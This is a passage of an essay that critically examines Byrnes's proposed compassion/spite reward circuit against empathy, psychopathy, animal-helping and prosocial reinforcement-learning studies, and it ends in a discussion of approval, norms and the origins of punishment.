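The change of sign between friends and enemies is the formula's most distinctive feature. Singer, Seymour and colleagues came close to testing it in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (2006). They recruited 16 men and 16 women to play a game for money with two strangers, who were actors. In each round, the volunteer could keep ten points or send them to the other player, which tripled them. The other player then returned up to ten points, which also tripled. One actor played fairly, returning large amounts, and the other returned small amounts. Afterwards, both men and women rated the fair player as more likeable, agreeable and attractive.

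Each volunteer then lay in a brain scanner with an actor on either side and used mirrors to see all three hands. A coloured arrow showed who was about to receive an electric shock and whether it would hurt. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in the fronto-insular cortex, part of the region that also responds to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the men showed no increase in this activity, while the women's response was slightly smaller than it had been for the fair player, a difference that was not statistically significant.

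The men also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. This difference was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. The women showed neither effect and expressed less desire for revenge than the men.

The men's results are roughly what the formula predicts if cheating makes F negative. Other work also suggests that people can enjoy punishing someone. *Neuroethology of Primate Social Behavior* (Chang, Brent and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that the chance to punish a traitor can motivate people as strongly as basic rewards do. Singer and colleagues suggest that people take satisfaction in seeing justice done even when someone else does the punishing.

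However, the extra activity in the nucleus accumbens was a difference between two conditions, so it could mean that the men enjoyed the unfair player's pain, that the fair player's pain reduced activity there, or both. If F had only fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, the unfair player's pain would still have been less unpleasant than the fair player's, without being pleasant. The correlation with revenge makes enjoyment more likely, but it doesn't prove that F became negative.

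The missing response in the men's fronto-insular cortex is also hard to interpret. In Byrnes's account, an observer must register an enemy's pain before he can enjoy it, so P should still be strongly negative. The result therefore fits the account if the fronto-insular cortex represents how unpleasant the observer finds the sight, but not if it represents P. The Israeli and Palestinian adolescents' early response, which was similar for both sides' pain, would fit a circuit that registers the feeling first and then applies the sign, but the scans of Singer's volunteers were too slow to show whether the same happened in them.

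The women's results pose a different problem for Byrnes's main suggestion, that F follows liking, because the women disliked the unfair player too. He could reply that they disliked a stingy player without regarding that player as an enemy, but then likeability ratings would be a poor measure of F.

The difference between men and women may also be unreliable, because the study had only 16 people of each sex. Singer and colleagues called for further experiments to confirm it and noted that physical punishment might have suited men more than financial or psychological punishment would. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* cites a later, large study of electrical brain activity that found no reliable sex difference in responses to other people's pain. That result casts doubt on a general difference in empathy, but doesn't directly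 address how men and women respond to someone who has cheated them.

### A wounded enemy and a successful friend

The reader who raised gratitude also asked about an apparent counterexample to the change of sign, a soldier who feels compassion for a wounded opponent while still wanting to defeat him. If F and P are both negative, the soldier should be pleased. The reader quoted a survey in Afghanistan that asked people whether they would help a wounded enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them. Sixty-three per cent said they would and 33 per cent said they would not. People may not do or feel what they tell an interviewer, but if even some of these answers are sincere, enmity doesn't always make another person's suffering pleasant.

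Byrnes answered that F can change from one moment to the next. The soldier may see an enemy when he looks at the uniform and a friend when he looks at the man's face. People partly control their attention, so they also have some choice in how they see the man. Some take pride in compassion and others in being ruthless, and this may affect what they choose.

Byrnes applies the same idea to a person who admires a rival. His example is a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan's killings and then acknowledges his talent as a leader. Byrnes guesses that F is negative during the first half of the sentence and positive during the second. He thinks people can switch between the two attitudes within a second or two but can't hold both at the same instant. This would be expected if the "friend" and "enemy" neurons inhibit each other.

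The reader proposed testing this by prompting people to think of what is admirable and then what is blameworthy about the same person, while electrodes record the muscles used in smiling and frowning. The two sets of muscles should contract alternately. Byrnes pointed out that nobody knows how facial expressions relate to the proposed parameter, and that rapid alternation could look like a mixture. Both objections are reasonable, but they mean that mixed feelings can't count against the theory until someone finds the relevant neurons, because Byrnes can attribute any mixture to alternation too fast to detect.

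The simple formula also leaves out the fact that spite can be satisfied. Someone who knocks down an opponent in a bar fight usually feels satisfied and doesn't keep kicking him for hours. With fixed values of A, F and P, the reward would stay positive for as long as the opponent suffered. Byrnes compares the desire to hurt someone with hunger, which fades after a meal. He adds that the satisfaction is a good feeling associated with the victim, which should make the victim seem a little less like an enemy. The rule for updating F would have this effect. It could also help explain why seeing a badly wounded opponent makes some people more merciful.

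Envy of a friend is the opposite problem. Suppose a woman's close friend wins a prize that she wanted too. With F at 0.8, P at 0.8 and A at 0.5, the model predicts a reward of 0.32, but she feels pain. The reader quoted Tesser and colleagues (1988), who wrote that when someone does better than us at a task that matters to us, the threat to our self-evaluation is greater the closer we are to that person.

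Byrnes used to regard envy as a social instinct, but now thinks it is the frustration of having something desirable vividly in mind and being unable to get it. A child who sees Sally drinking juice is reminded of drinking juice, and is unhappy because he has none. He might feel the same if he opened his lunch bag and found the usual juice missing. But when Sally has the juice, she seems to be the cause of the bad feeling, so F shifts towards enemy and the child looks for a reason to blame her.

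On this view, the woman receives two rewards at once, a positive one for her friend's joy and a negative one for the prize she didn't get. This is a sensible way to save the formula, since nobody claims the circuit is the only source of reward. But frustration alone doesn't explain why closeness makes things worse. Perhaps a close friend's success is harder to stop thinking about, or makes it easier to imagine winning the prize oneself. To test this, researchers could make a stranger's success equally vivid and see whether it hurts as much.

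### Arousal and callousness

The boss example is weak evidence that arousal magnifies sympathy. A boss in a bad mood may criticise her employee's work, so the employee has selfish reasons to react strongly to how she feels. Other cases seem to go the other way. Many people would feel more for a lost toddler than for a tall man in similar distress, although the man could do them more harm. Byrnes could answer that a crying child is arousing too, or that people regard children as friends by default, but either answer would require measuring A or F separately.

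People who seem to lack sympathy might provide a better test. The review *The anatomy of empathy* describes psychopathy as a disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt, antisocial behaviour and impulsivity. If A were always low in people with psychopathy, they would care little about their friends' suffering, and if arousal magnifies everything, their other feelings would be shallow too. But a weak conspecific flag or a weak feeling signal would also make them callous.

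*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment by Meffert and colleagues in which adults with and without psychopathy watched clips of painful things happening to a hand, first without special instructions and then while imagining what the person in the clip felt. They also experienced the same events themselves. When participants simply watched, brain activity overlapped less with the response to their own pain in those with psychopathy than in the others. When the researchers asked them to imagine the person's feelings, the overlap was similar in both groups.

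This suggests that people with psychopathy can represent another person's pain but don't do so automatically. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites other research that draws the same distinction between automatic and deliberate empathy. In Byrnes's terms, seeing the hand may fail to turn on the conspecific flag, or the flag may turn on without triggering the feeling signal. Low arousal could contribute if it makes other people less likely to attract attention, but the experiment doesn't identify it as the cause. Deliberate imagination may also produce the overlap through a slower process that has little to do with the brief, involuntary signal in his theory.

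Motivation could matter too. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most studies have only shown people emotional material and recorded their reactions. Someone who reacts weakly may be capable of a normal reaction but pay less attention to emotional things, or have less interest in reacting to them.

Evidence from the amygdala is more directly relevant, because Byrnes suspects that the amygdala contains the predictor that raises arousal in response to sights and sounds. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* reports that women with more psychopathic traits did not have a weaker amygdala response when they viewed people helping or harming each other. This is only weak evidence against low arousal, because the study detected no amygdala response in the women as a whole, which left little for psychopathy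 to reduce. In women with higher psychopathy scores, the amygdala's activity was less closely connected with that of other regions.

If arousal magnifies everything, callous people should also be less concerned about harm to themselves. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* compared how averse people with dementia were to harming others and to harming themselves. Patients with more callous and unemotional traits were less averse to harming others and somewhat less averse to harming themselves, and the two associations were similar in size. Patients with more egocentric traits were less averse to harming others, but not clearly less averse to harming themselves. A general loss of arousal would produce the result for callous traits. But the study was small and didn't measure arousal, and dementia can affect much else that influences such choices.

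At the other end of the scale, extreme altruists show greater overlap in the anterior insula, which fits a stronger feeling signal at least as well as it fits stronger arousal.

Byrnes predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He reasons that someone at the edge of their vision barely affects them, but they still react to someone who looks them in the eye. He hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't consider it a strong one.

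A better test would measure arousal at the moment someone notices another person. Resting heart rate reflects a person's general state, and skin conductance changes too slowly. Pupil width follows changes over about a second, so it could show whether a larger jump in arousal precedes a stronger reaction. If Byrnes is right, a jump should increase both sympathy for friends and pleasure at the misfortunes of enemies. A theory in which some people are kinder than others would predict that people with more sympathy show less spite. Researchers could also raise arousal with a sudden noise just before the other person appears, which would avoid the problem that important people have real power over the observer.

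### Helping in rats and monkeys

Nearly all complex social animals have inborn ways of helping and hurting their own kind, such as grooming and biting. Byrnes argues that if evolution favoured these fixed behaviours, it probably also favoured rewards that let animals learn more flexible ways to help or hurt. He finds clear signs of flexible helping in rodents. Márquez and colleagues reported in 2015 that rats choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that benefits another rat. Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats free others from a restraint, though by Byrnes's description they do so only when they feel friendly towards the captive.

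This selective helping resembles the effect of a positive F, but there are simpler explanations. Rats are social, and opening the restraint gives the rescuer a companion. A rescuer that prefers the company of familiar kinds of rat will also be selective about which rats it frees. Experiments in which the captive comes out into a separate compartment are therefore the most informative, because the rescuer gains no company. Millidge cites rats that give up food to spare another rat a shock. This is harder to explain by a desire for company, but the rats may just find the other rat's squeals unpleasant.

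Byrnes acknowledges that his circuit is not needed to explain the results of either the maze or the restraint experiment. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and an inborn detector might make that sound rewarding. A rat with this detector would help its companions without any signal trained on its own feelings. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by giving a rat a silent cue of another's distress, whose meaning it had learned only from its own experience. If the rat helped as readily as when it heard squeals, a squeal detector could not be the whole explanation.

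Research on monkeys shows that brain areas involved in reward respond to other individuals' outcomes. Chang and colleagues describe one part of the anterior cingulate cortex that responds when a monkey shares or gives away a reward, and a neighbouring part that responds when it forgoes one. Parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex process both social and non-social rewards. Chang and colleagues think social behaviour evolved largely by reusing older mechanisms for finding food and avoiding danger. This fits Byrnes's idea that a general arousal system also magnifies sympathy. However, these brain areas learn from experience, so we can't tell from their responses whether the original reward came from an inborn social circuit or from something like food.

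Monkeys also pay more attention to individuals who could affect them. Rhesus macaques prefer to look at pictures of dominant monkeys over subordinate ones, although they soon look away from dominant males. This supports the idea that high-stakes individuals are more arousing, but it doesn't show that macaques feel more sympathy for them.

There is much less evidence for spite in animals. Rats threaten and attack one another, but Byrnes found no evidence either way on whether they make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate, so he thinks rats may have only the compassionate half of the circuit. The clearest sign of the spiteful half would be a rat that learned to press a lever to shock a rival, when doing so brought it no food, mate or territory and the rival was too far away to fight.

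## Whether people help by planning, by habit or by reflex

A woman who drops a coin in a beggar's cup may be acting on a plan, a habit or a reflex, and someone watching her couldn't tell which. If Byrnes is right, an inborn reward has taught her to want other people to feel better, and she gives because she expects the coin to help. But she may also give because she always does, or because the man's face sets off an urge she was born with.

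In *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) distinguish between helping by planning, by habit and by reflex. They took this distinction from research on how animals and machines make decisions. Cushman and Crockett had each applied it to moral judgement in 2013.

### Three reasons to give a coin

A person who acts in a goal-directed way chooses by predicting the outcome. The woman expects the man to buy a hot meal and feel better, and she wants that to happen. If she hears that a café now feeds him for free, she can change her mind immediately. Choosing this way depends on working memory, so she does it less well when she is busy with something else.

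A habitual act repeats what brought reward in the past. Perhaps the woman gave a coin at this corner years ago and felt good when the man thanked her. After giving on a few hundred mornings, she reaches into her pocket before she thinks about him.

A Pavlovian act is an inborn response to a cue. The man's miserable face draws the woman towards him and gives her an urge to help, whether or not helping works. She can learn to respond the same way to new cues, such as his blanket, but bad results don't teach her a better response. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that she must also feel concern for him to have the urge.

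Two changes would therefore separate the three routes:

| What changes | Goal-directed | Habitual | Pavlovian |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the coin can't help him | She stops giving | She keeps giving | She still feels the urge |
| She no longer feels concern for him | She stops giving | She keeps giving | The urge disappears |

Gęsiarz and Crockett find some evidence for each route. When people play a game repeatedly, they cooperate more if they are likely to meet the same partner again, which requires looking ahead. Habit may explain a result by Crumpler and Grossman, who let people donate to a charity but reduced their own donation by the same amount, so the charity received the same total whatever people gave. People still gave away about 20 per cent of their money. Similarly, rats that have pressed a lever for sweetened water many times keep pressing it after the water has come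 to make them feel sick. But the donors may have been pursuing another goal, such as feeling generous, rather than acting out of habit.

The evidence for an inborn response comes from small children, who start to help at about 12 months and to share and console at about 15 months. Before 24 months, they don't seem to choose actions by the predicted value of the outcome. Encouragement from parents doesn't make them help more, and rewards can make 20-month-olds help less. This suggests that some helping starts before children can plan it, which is a difficulty for Byrnes's account. He could answer that an inborn reward has already trained some simple helpful actions by then, and that a reward from an adult is a poor substitute for it, but nobody has shown this.

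Gęsiarz and Crockett doubt that the brain handles decisions about helping separately from other decisions. If the brain has circuits specialised for helping, they think those circuits are either part of the general decision systems or connected to them as inputs and outputs. Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit would be an input, since it supplies reward to a learning system that also deals with food and money.

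### A task that separates planning from habit

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) used a two-step task to measure how much people plan when someone else's welfare is at stake. Researchers in this area call goal-directed choice "model-based" and habitual choice "model-free".

On each trial, the participant first picks one of two images. One image leads to a blue zone about 70 per cent of the time and to a yellow zone otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Inside the zone, the participant picks one of two pictures, and a painful electric shock may follow. The risk of a shock for each picture drifts over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

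Trials are most informative when an image leads to the less likely zone. Suppose a participant picks the left image, lands in the yellow zone and gets a shock. A shock counts as 0 and no shock as 1, every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.4. For simplicity, each zone has a single value instead of one for each picture. The shock lowers the yellow zone's value to 0.3.

A purely model-free learner blames the image she picked. The left image also falls to 0.3, the right image stays at 0.5, and she switches to the right. A purely model-based learner works out where each image will probably take her:

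left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44

right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36

She stays with the left image because the right one is more likely to take her back to the yellow zone. The two learners therefore make opposite choices after the same shock.

Most people do some of each, so researchers estimate a weight, ω, for every participant:

value = ω × (model-based value) + (1 − ω) × (model-free value)

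A pure planner has an ω of 1, and someone who only repeats what worked has an ω of 0.

### Planning for a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues analysed data from 36 people, who each made 272 choices. In some blocks they tried to avoid shocks to themselves, and in others to a stranger. At the end, each participant received a tenth of the shocks they had accumulated for themselves, and the stranger received a tenth of the shocks from the other blocks.

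The average ω was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger, an effect size of 0.40. The difference is modest. In the worked trial, both weights favour switching to the right image, by about 0.05 for oneself and 0.07 for the stranger. The difference arose after shocks, when people were quicker to abandon an image that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, even if it had led to the dangerous zone only by bad luck. After trials without a shock, they treated the stranger and themselves alike.

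Because ω is a relative weight, a lower value for the stranger could reflect less planning or more model-free influence. A separate analysis found that signs of planning were about equally strong for both recipients, while the model-free influence was stronger for the stranger. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people automatically avoid potentially harmful actions, which would be useful in social life.

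The researchers consider laziness an unlikely explanation, because careless participants should also have responded differently when the stranger was spared, and participants rated the stranger's shocks just as unpleasant as their own. But they don't rule it out. Their task also gave nobody a reason to plan, since in simulations pure planners and pure model-free learners received about the same number of shocks.

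Two later experiments used a version of the task in which planning leads to higher rewards. Participants choose between spaceships that each fly to a fixed planet, where they earn points. Two pairs of spaceships fly to the same two planets. Someone who plans can learn from one pair that a planet gives many points and immediately use that when choosing from the other pair, whereas a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

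Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial learning*, seated the recipient about a metre from the player and had the recipient rate the player's performance. Their 36 players relied on planning to a similar extent for both people. Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, tested 92 adults who played either for themselves or for an anonymous future participant. The model-based weight was 0.37 for oneself and 0.24 for the other person, and players earned an average of 662 points for themselves but only 624 for the other. (Huang and colleagues estimated the two kinds of influence separately, so these weights aren't comparable with ω.)

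Huang and colleagues think people are less willing to make a mental effort for a stranger than for themselves. The gap was smaller in people who give more weight to others when dividing money, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Navidi and colleagues found no gap, perhaps because the recipient was present or because their sample of 36 was too small to detect one.

These three experiments gave different results on what changes when people choose for someone else. Lockwood and colleagues found a stronger model-free influence, and Huang and colleagues found less planning. But in all three, people used what they knew about the task to benefit the other person.

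*Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) offers more direct evidence of flexible choice. Participants learned which options brought money for themselves and which brought shocks for another person. In one model, people predict the money and the shocks separately and weigh them by their current value. This model described the participants' choices better than one in which people store a single combined value from past results. Someone who predicts the two separately can respond at once when the shocks stop or the money loses its appeal.

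### Learning about money and learning about pain

How well people learn for others seems to depend on what is at stake. In an experiment that Lockwood and others published in 2016, participants learned to earn money for themselves and for other people. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning whilst learning to help others is preserved* describes such a task, in which participants choose between two symbols, one with a 75 per cent chance of earning points and the other with a 25 per cent chance. They play for themselves, for another person or for no one. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* calls the reward-prediction error "prosocial" when the points go to someone else.

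The 2016 participants had a lower learning rate when they played for others, a large effect (0.87). *When implicit prosociality trumps selfishness* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) reports this figure, along with a similar experiment that used pain and got a different result. Each of the 96 participants in that experiment, all men, chose between two symbols, one with a 30 per cent chance of a painful shock and the other with a 70 per cent chance. The shocks went to the participant in half the blocks and apparently to a man beside the brain scanner, who was an actor, in the other half.

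The men made better choices for the other man than for themselves. According to the regression, a typical participant made the best available choice about 81 per cent of the time for the other man and 78 per cent of the time for himself. The learning rates were the same, but the men acted more consistently on what they had learned. Lengersdorff and colleagues measured this with a parameter, β, which sets how strongly a difference in value affects a choice:

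probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here V_A and V_B are the values of the two symbols. The average β was 4.73 when the men chose for themselves and 5.53 when they chose for the other man. If V_A were 0.2 higher than V_B, a man with the average β would choose A 72 per cent of the time for himself and 75 per cent for the other man.

The two experiments need not conflict. Lengersdorff and colleagues cite earlier work in which people paid more to protect others from pain than to protect themselves, so a stranger's pain may matter more to people than a stranger's income. The experiments also found differences in separate parts of the learning process. A high learning rate isn't always good, because someone with a rate near 1 would give up the safer symbol after one unlucky shock. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement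 Learning* reports that more empathic young people performed better for others, but with lower learning rates.

The results with pain are also consistent with the finding that people are more model-free when they try to spare a stranger. Lengersdorff's task had only one step, so it couldn't distinguish planning from habit. In Lockwood's two-step task, being more model-free did not leave the stranger worse off. Strong concern about another person's pain could make someone choose more carefully between two symbols and drop any image that had just led to a shock.

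The men who said they easily catch other people's emotions had the largest advantage in β for the other man. This fits Byrnes's idea that a signal of another person's feeling produces reward. But those who said other people's problems upset them had a smaller advantage, which his account doesn't obviously predict.

### Two meanings of "model-based"

In the two-step task, a choice is model-based only if the person works out where an action will lead. Byrnes uses the term more broadly, to include value estimates learned from past reward, much as in model-free learning. The participant in the worked trial may dislike the thought of the left image because a shock has just followed it, and then remember that the left image usually leads to the blue zone. Both thoughts belong to the same model-based system in Byrnes's sense, but only the second counts as model-based in the experiment.

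The shift from 0.55 to 0.45 therefore doesn't count against his view, because it concerns how people use what they have learned, not whether another person's pain acts as a negative reward. The reduced planning that Huang and colleagues found doesn't count against it either, since planning takes effort and an anonymous future participant may produce only a weak social reward.

*Neurocomputational basis of learning when choices simultaneously affect both oneself and others* reports three studies in which people combined their own outcomes and another person's into one value and did not simulate how the other person would value the options. These findings don't contradict Byrnes's idea of a brief empathetic simulation, because that simulation only registers how someone seems to feel and doesn't require the observer to work out that person's preferences.

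A brain-imaging study that Turhan (2026) describes in *New publication in Nature Communications* supports the broader sense of the term. Participants valued people differently after imagining pleasant encounters with them. The striatum responded when an imagined encounter was better than expected, much as it does to real events. Thoughts can evidently train values without external reward, as Byrnes's account requires, but the study doesn't show that an inborn social circuit was responsible.

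Other findings are harder for Byrnes to explain. If toddlers help before they can choose actions by predicting outcomes, then reward-trained planning can't explain how kindness begins. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* also describes a study by Crockett and colleagues in which people were more reluctant to profit from a stranger's shocks than from their own. The more reluctant they were, the less their striatum responded to money earned by hurting the stranger, but their reluctance did not depend on how strongly their insula and cingulate cortex responded to the stranger's pain. If sympathy were the main reason for their restraint, we would expect the response to pain to matter more. Byrnes could attribute the restraint to a learned dislike of money earned by hurting others, but he would then have to explain which reward produced that dislike.

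People's reliance on moral rules seems to change with experience too. In Lockwood's experiment, the people who most firmly rejected harming an innocent person to help several others were the most model-free when they tried to spare the stranger. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with a calculation of costs and benefits. Over 13 choices, participants came to rely more on whichever approach had produced better consequences. A fixed reflex wouldn't change in this way, but these results don't explain why people regarded some consequences as better.

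The experiments support the claim that adults can plan flexibly for other people's benefit, and that other people's outcomes train their choices. In Lockwood's study, the ventral striatum tracked unexpected shocks and unexpected relief to a similar degree for a stranger and for the participant, as one would expect if both people's pain entered the same learning system. But adults have had decades to learn that hurting people is wrong, so their behaviour can't show that the original reward was inborn.

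The beggar example suggests a more demanding test. Researchers could train people to press a button that relieves another person's pain, then tell them that an anaesthetic has made the person numb, although his face still twitches as if in pain. People who press out of habit should carry on, and those who respond to the face should still feel an urge to press. If Byrnes is right that reward depends on what people believe about another's feelings, most people should soon stop. Testing young children, who have had less time to learn rules about helping, would give better evidence on whether the reward is inborn.

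## Wanting approval: status, norms and pride

A woman who gives a beggar a coin may feel better about it if a friend is standing beside her. Byrnes used to treat the wish for approval as a separate drive. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he now argues that the compassion/spite circuit produces Approval Reward without any extra parts, because the circuit is most active when the other person is thinking about us.

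### Why being looked at matters

Suppose a man counts Zoe as a friend, and she turns to look at him. In Byrnes's account, this happens:

1. Zoe's attention has gone to the man, so she is thinking about him.
2. An inborn detector in his brainstem responds to the eye contact. It turns on the conspecific flag and raises his arousal.
3. His brain registers how Zoe seems to feel at that moment.
4. If she seems pleased, he receives a positive reward. If she seems displeased, he receives a negative one.
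5. Because many of these rewards arrive while Zoe is thinking about him, he comes to want her to be pleased with him in particular.

The inborn circuit doesn't need to identify what Zoe's pleasure is about, as its illustrative formula, r = C · A · F · P, shows. Suppose Zoe is a friend (F = 0.8) in a good mood (P = 0.6). The man's arousal (A) might be 0.2 when he hears her laughing across the room and 0.9 when she smiles straight at him, giving rewards of about 0.10 and 0.43. After twenty moments of each kind, more than four-fifths of his total reward has come while she was attending to him.

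A face turning towards him, even behind sunglasses, has a similar effect to eye contact, and so does a voice saying "hey". Byrnes expects such detectors to be very old, since a mouse should stop hiding and run once a fox has noticed it.

However, Zoe may look at the man while feeling good about something else. Byrnes accepts this, and thinks that someone who brings Zoe good news enjoys her happiness directly and that any admiration she feels for the messenger is a bonus. If so, people should also dread delivering bad news that they had no part in, as many do. A friend who often talks to the man about her own troubles is a harder case. He would receive a negative reward each time she approached, and his brain would have to learn that the cause is her troubles and not her opinion of him, which it presumably sometimes gets wrong.

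Byrnes once thought we most want to be admired by people we admire. He now thinks we most want approval from people who raise our arousal because the stakes with them seem high, as long as we don't see them as enemies. A boss whom an employee only mildly likes can therefore still delight her with a compliment. The two ideas overlap, because admiring someone gives that person power over us. Both fit the behaviour of Byrnes's nine-year-old son, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

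The same mechanism might explain why people look away when they are embarrassed. Eye contact strengthens each person's reaction to the other, so disapproval feels worst during eye contact. Byrnes allows that covering one's face could instead be a separate inborn reaction or a custom.

### Credit, prestige and norms

Byrnes traces three familiar motives to Approval Reward. The first is the wish to get credit and avoid blame. A person who helps a friend sees that she is pleased with him and learns to want to help again. He would get the same reward if she only believed he had helped, so Byrnes expects the same drive to lead to flattery, sugar-coated reports and officials who pretend not to have noticed a problem.

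People also want prestige. Some people are glad to see us whatever we have just done, and their gladness is rewarding each time we meet. Byrnes distinguishes prestige from dominance, which is status based on fear. He suspects that a parallel circuit for dominance produces reward when someone else seems frightened or submissive, again most strongly when that person is looking at us. As he describes it, this circuit might also make us enjoy seeing a friend give in to a bully who is threatening us both. He suggests that the brain could prevent this by switching the circuit off whenever we are afraid.

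Approval Reward also leads people to follow norms. If a teenager's friends admire honesty or skateboarding, she will want them to associate her with it. Which norms she follows depends on whose opinion matters to her. Byrnes remarks that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but ignore or openly defy 40-year-olds. He also thinks most people who rebel against convention are following the norms of some other group, perhaps one they know only from films. Even the first person to wear a new fashion, who has no existing norm to follow, hopes her friends will like it.

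This makes the content of norms fairly arbitrary. People may come to care about an activity mainly because others do, and those others may have started for the same reason.

The reward depends on how other people seem to feel, which can differ from how they actually feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old boy who begged Byrnes to watch him beat the boss of a video game. Byrnes said both before and after watching that he didn't care, but the boy beamed and thanked him. Byrnes thinks the boy found the victory exciting and so assumed that anyone watching would too. Most children learn to correct this mistake as they get older, although Byrnes says he still tends to feel that readers share his excitement about every technical detail.

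### Pride and self-image

A thought can trigger Approval Reward as well. A man whose friends like baggy jeans may put on a pair, imagine for an instant what his friends would say, and feel a faint version of the pleasure that real praise would bring. Byrnes thinks this feeling is pride. He compares it to an addiction, because the reward is always available and requires only a slight shift of attention.

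He says he wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds over sixteen waking hours. The number is a guess, and he thinks people mostly don't notice themselves doing it. For example, when someone important to him praises one of his posts, he immediately wants to reread it, and he worked out only recently that he was imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph. He may be right, but if the imagining is usually too subtle to notice, a person's report of no imagined audience isn't evidence against his claim.

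Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why people regard some of their wishes as truly their own and others as temptations. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, he will probably say he loves the outdoors but is addicted to a silly book. If they admire well-read people instead, he might say he loves books but is too restless to sit still.

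According to Byrnes, this happens because thinking about oneself brings to mind how one looks to others. The thought "I am a person who walks" therefore seems good or bad partly depending on what those people admire. He argues that people treat a wish as their own when it still seems good in such a thought. They then use willpower to pursue it, and would strengthen it if they could. Such a thought can also be appealing for reasons unrelated to other people, so he doesn't claim that approval determines a person's whole self-image.

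Byrnes used to favour a simpler explanation, which he associates with sociologists such as Erving Goffman: people want admirable traits, so they talk themselves into believing they have them. He still thinks wishful thinking is common, but in his newer account the man needn't believe anything false. The man may know exactly how often he reads and walks, and still identify with only one of these activities.

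### Is status the real goal?

Many writers treat prestige as the main goal and everything else as a means to it. A common version adds that people deceive themselves about their motives, perhaps because sincere people are more convincing. Byrnes attributes the idea of an evolved instinct for self-deception to the biologist Robert Trivers and to Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018).

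Byrnes objects that status, like any other learned concept, is too abstract for the genome to specify as a goal. He also doubts that evolution could make people blind to one particular fact about themselves. He compares this to editing the code that trains an image classifier so that the finished system misidentifies the tyres of one model of car. No such edit exists, because the code contains nothing about cars. Both objections depend on his view that the brain learns its concepts from scratch, so they won't persuade someone who thinks social concepts are partly inborn.

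His other argument, which doesn't depend on that premise, is that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone around them to despise them for it. Pride can explain this if they imagine that someone absent, even a cartoon character, approves of them. A person who wanted only to end up with high status would keep quiet. But a defender of the status theory could answer that people misjudge what will earn them status, or hope to win admirers later. Byrnes calls the disagreement about prestige minor because both theories predict much the same behaviour.

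Byrnes argues that evolution built in a desire for approval because people are not very good at pursuing their long-term interests, even though a clever person could work out that friends are useful. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries even when they know the consequences. Similarly, someone who valued approval only for its benefits would often forget to seek it, or not bother. Wanting approval for its own sake wastes some effort but avoids this problem.

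### A separate drive, or the cost of surprising people

Another rival hypothesis is that Byrnes's general picture is right but approval has its own inborn circuit. This would easily explain why some people care a great deal about being admired and rather little about anyone's suffering. Byrnes, who proposes one circuit for both, explains the difference by saying that the circuit trains whatever desire fits the occasions when it is active. A person will learn to want approval if her circuit responds mainly when others are looking at her, and will learn more compassion if it often responds to people who haven't noticed her.

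This is possible, but then we can't infer the number of circuits from the strengths of the two desires, and someone would have to find the cells involved. If silencing one group of neurons removed an animal's interest in how its companions react to it but left its concern for them intact, that would be evidence against a single circuit.

Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett offered a third alternative in 2021, which they called the "sense of should". They argue that people conform to avoid the extra effort that comes from being unpredictable to others. If a man behaves in ways his colleagues don't expect, they will react in ways he doesn't expect, and he will have to work harder to anticipate them. Doing what they expect keeps his surroundings manageable, so he has a reason to conform even without a special reward for their good opinion.

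This could explain many dull conventions, such as facing the door in a lift, that hardly anyone follows to win admiration. It explains less well why someone would start a new fashion, hoping to impress people by surprising them. The two theories also make different predictions about pleasant surprises. Suppose a quiet employee considers giving a brilliant speech that nobody expects. Approval Reward should attract her to the idea, whereas the drawback of being unpredictable should put her off. People often feel both, and a brain could have both motives.

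### How punishment gets started

Byrnes suggested that people punish those who break norms for the same reason they follow norms, which is to win approval. If my friends admire honesty, criticising a liar in front of them connects me with honesty in their minds. One of his readers objected that this motive can keep punishment going but cannot start it. Someone who has never seen a norm enforced has no reason to think that punishing a liar will please anyone. If approval were everyone's only motive, nobody would punish first, so there would be no example to learn from. The reader added that sympathy for victims could start the punishment of harmful acts, but that people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

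Byrnes replied with a model in two steps. In the first step, Alice wants pizza for dinner, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth's campaign for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy. Alice gets angry and punishes Beth, though no norm is involved and nobody approves.

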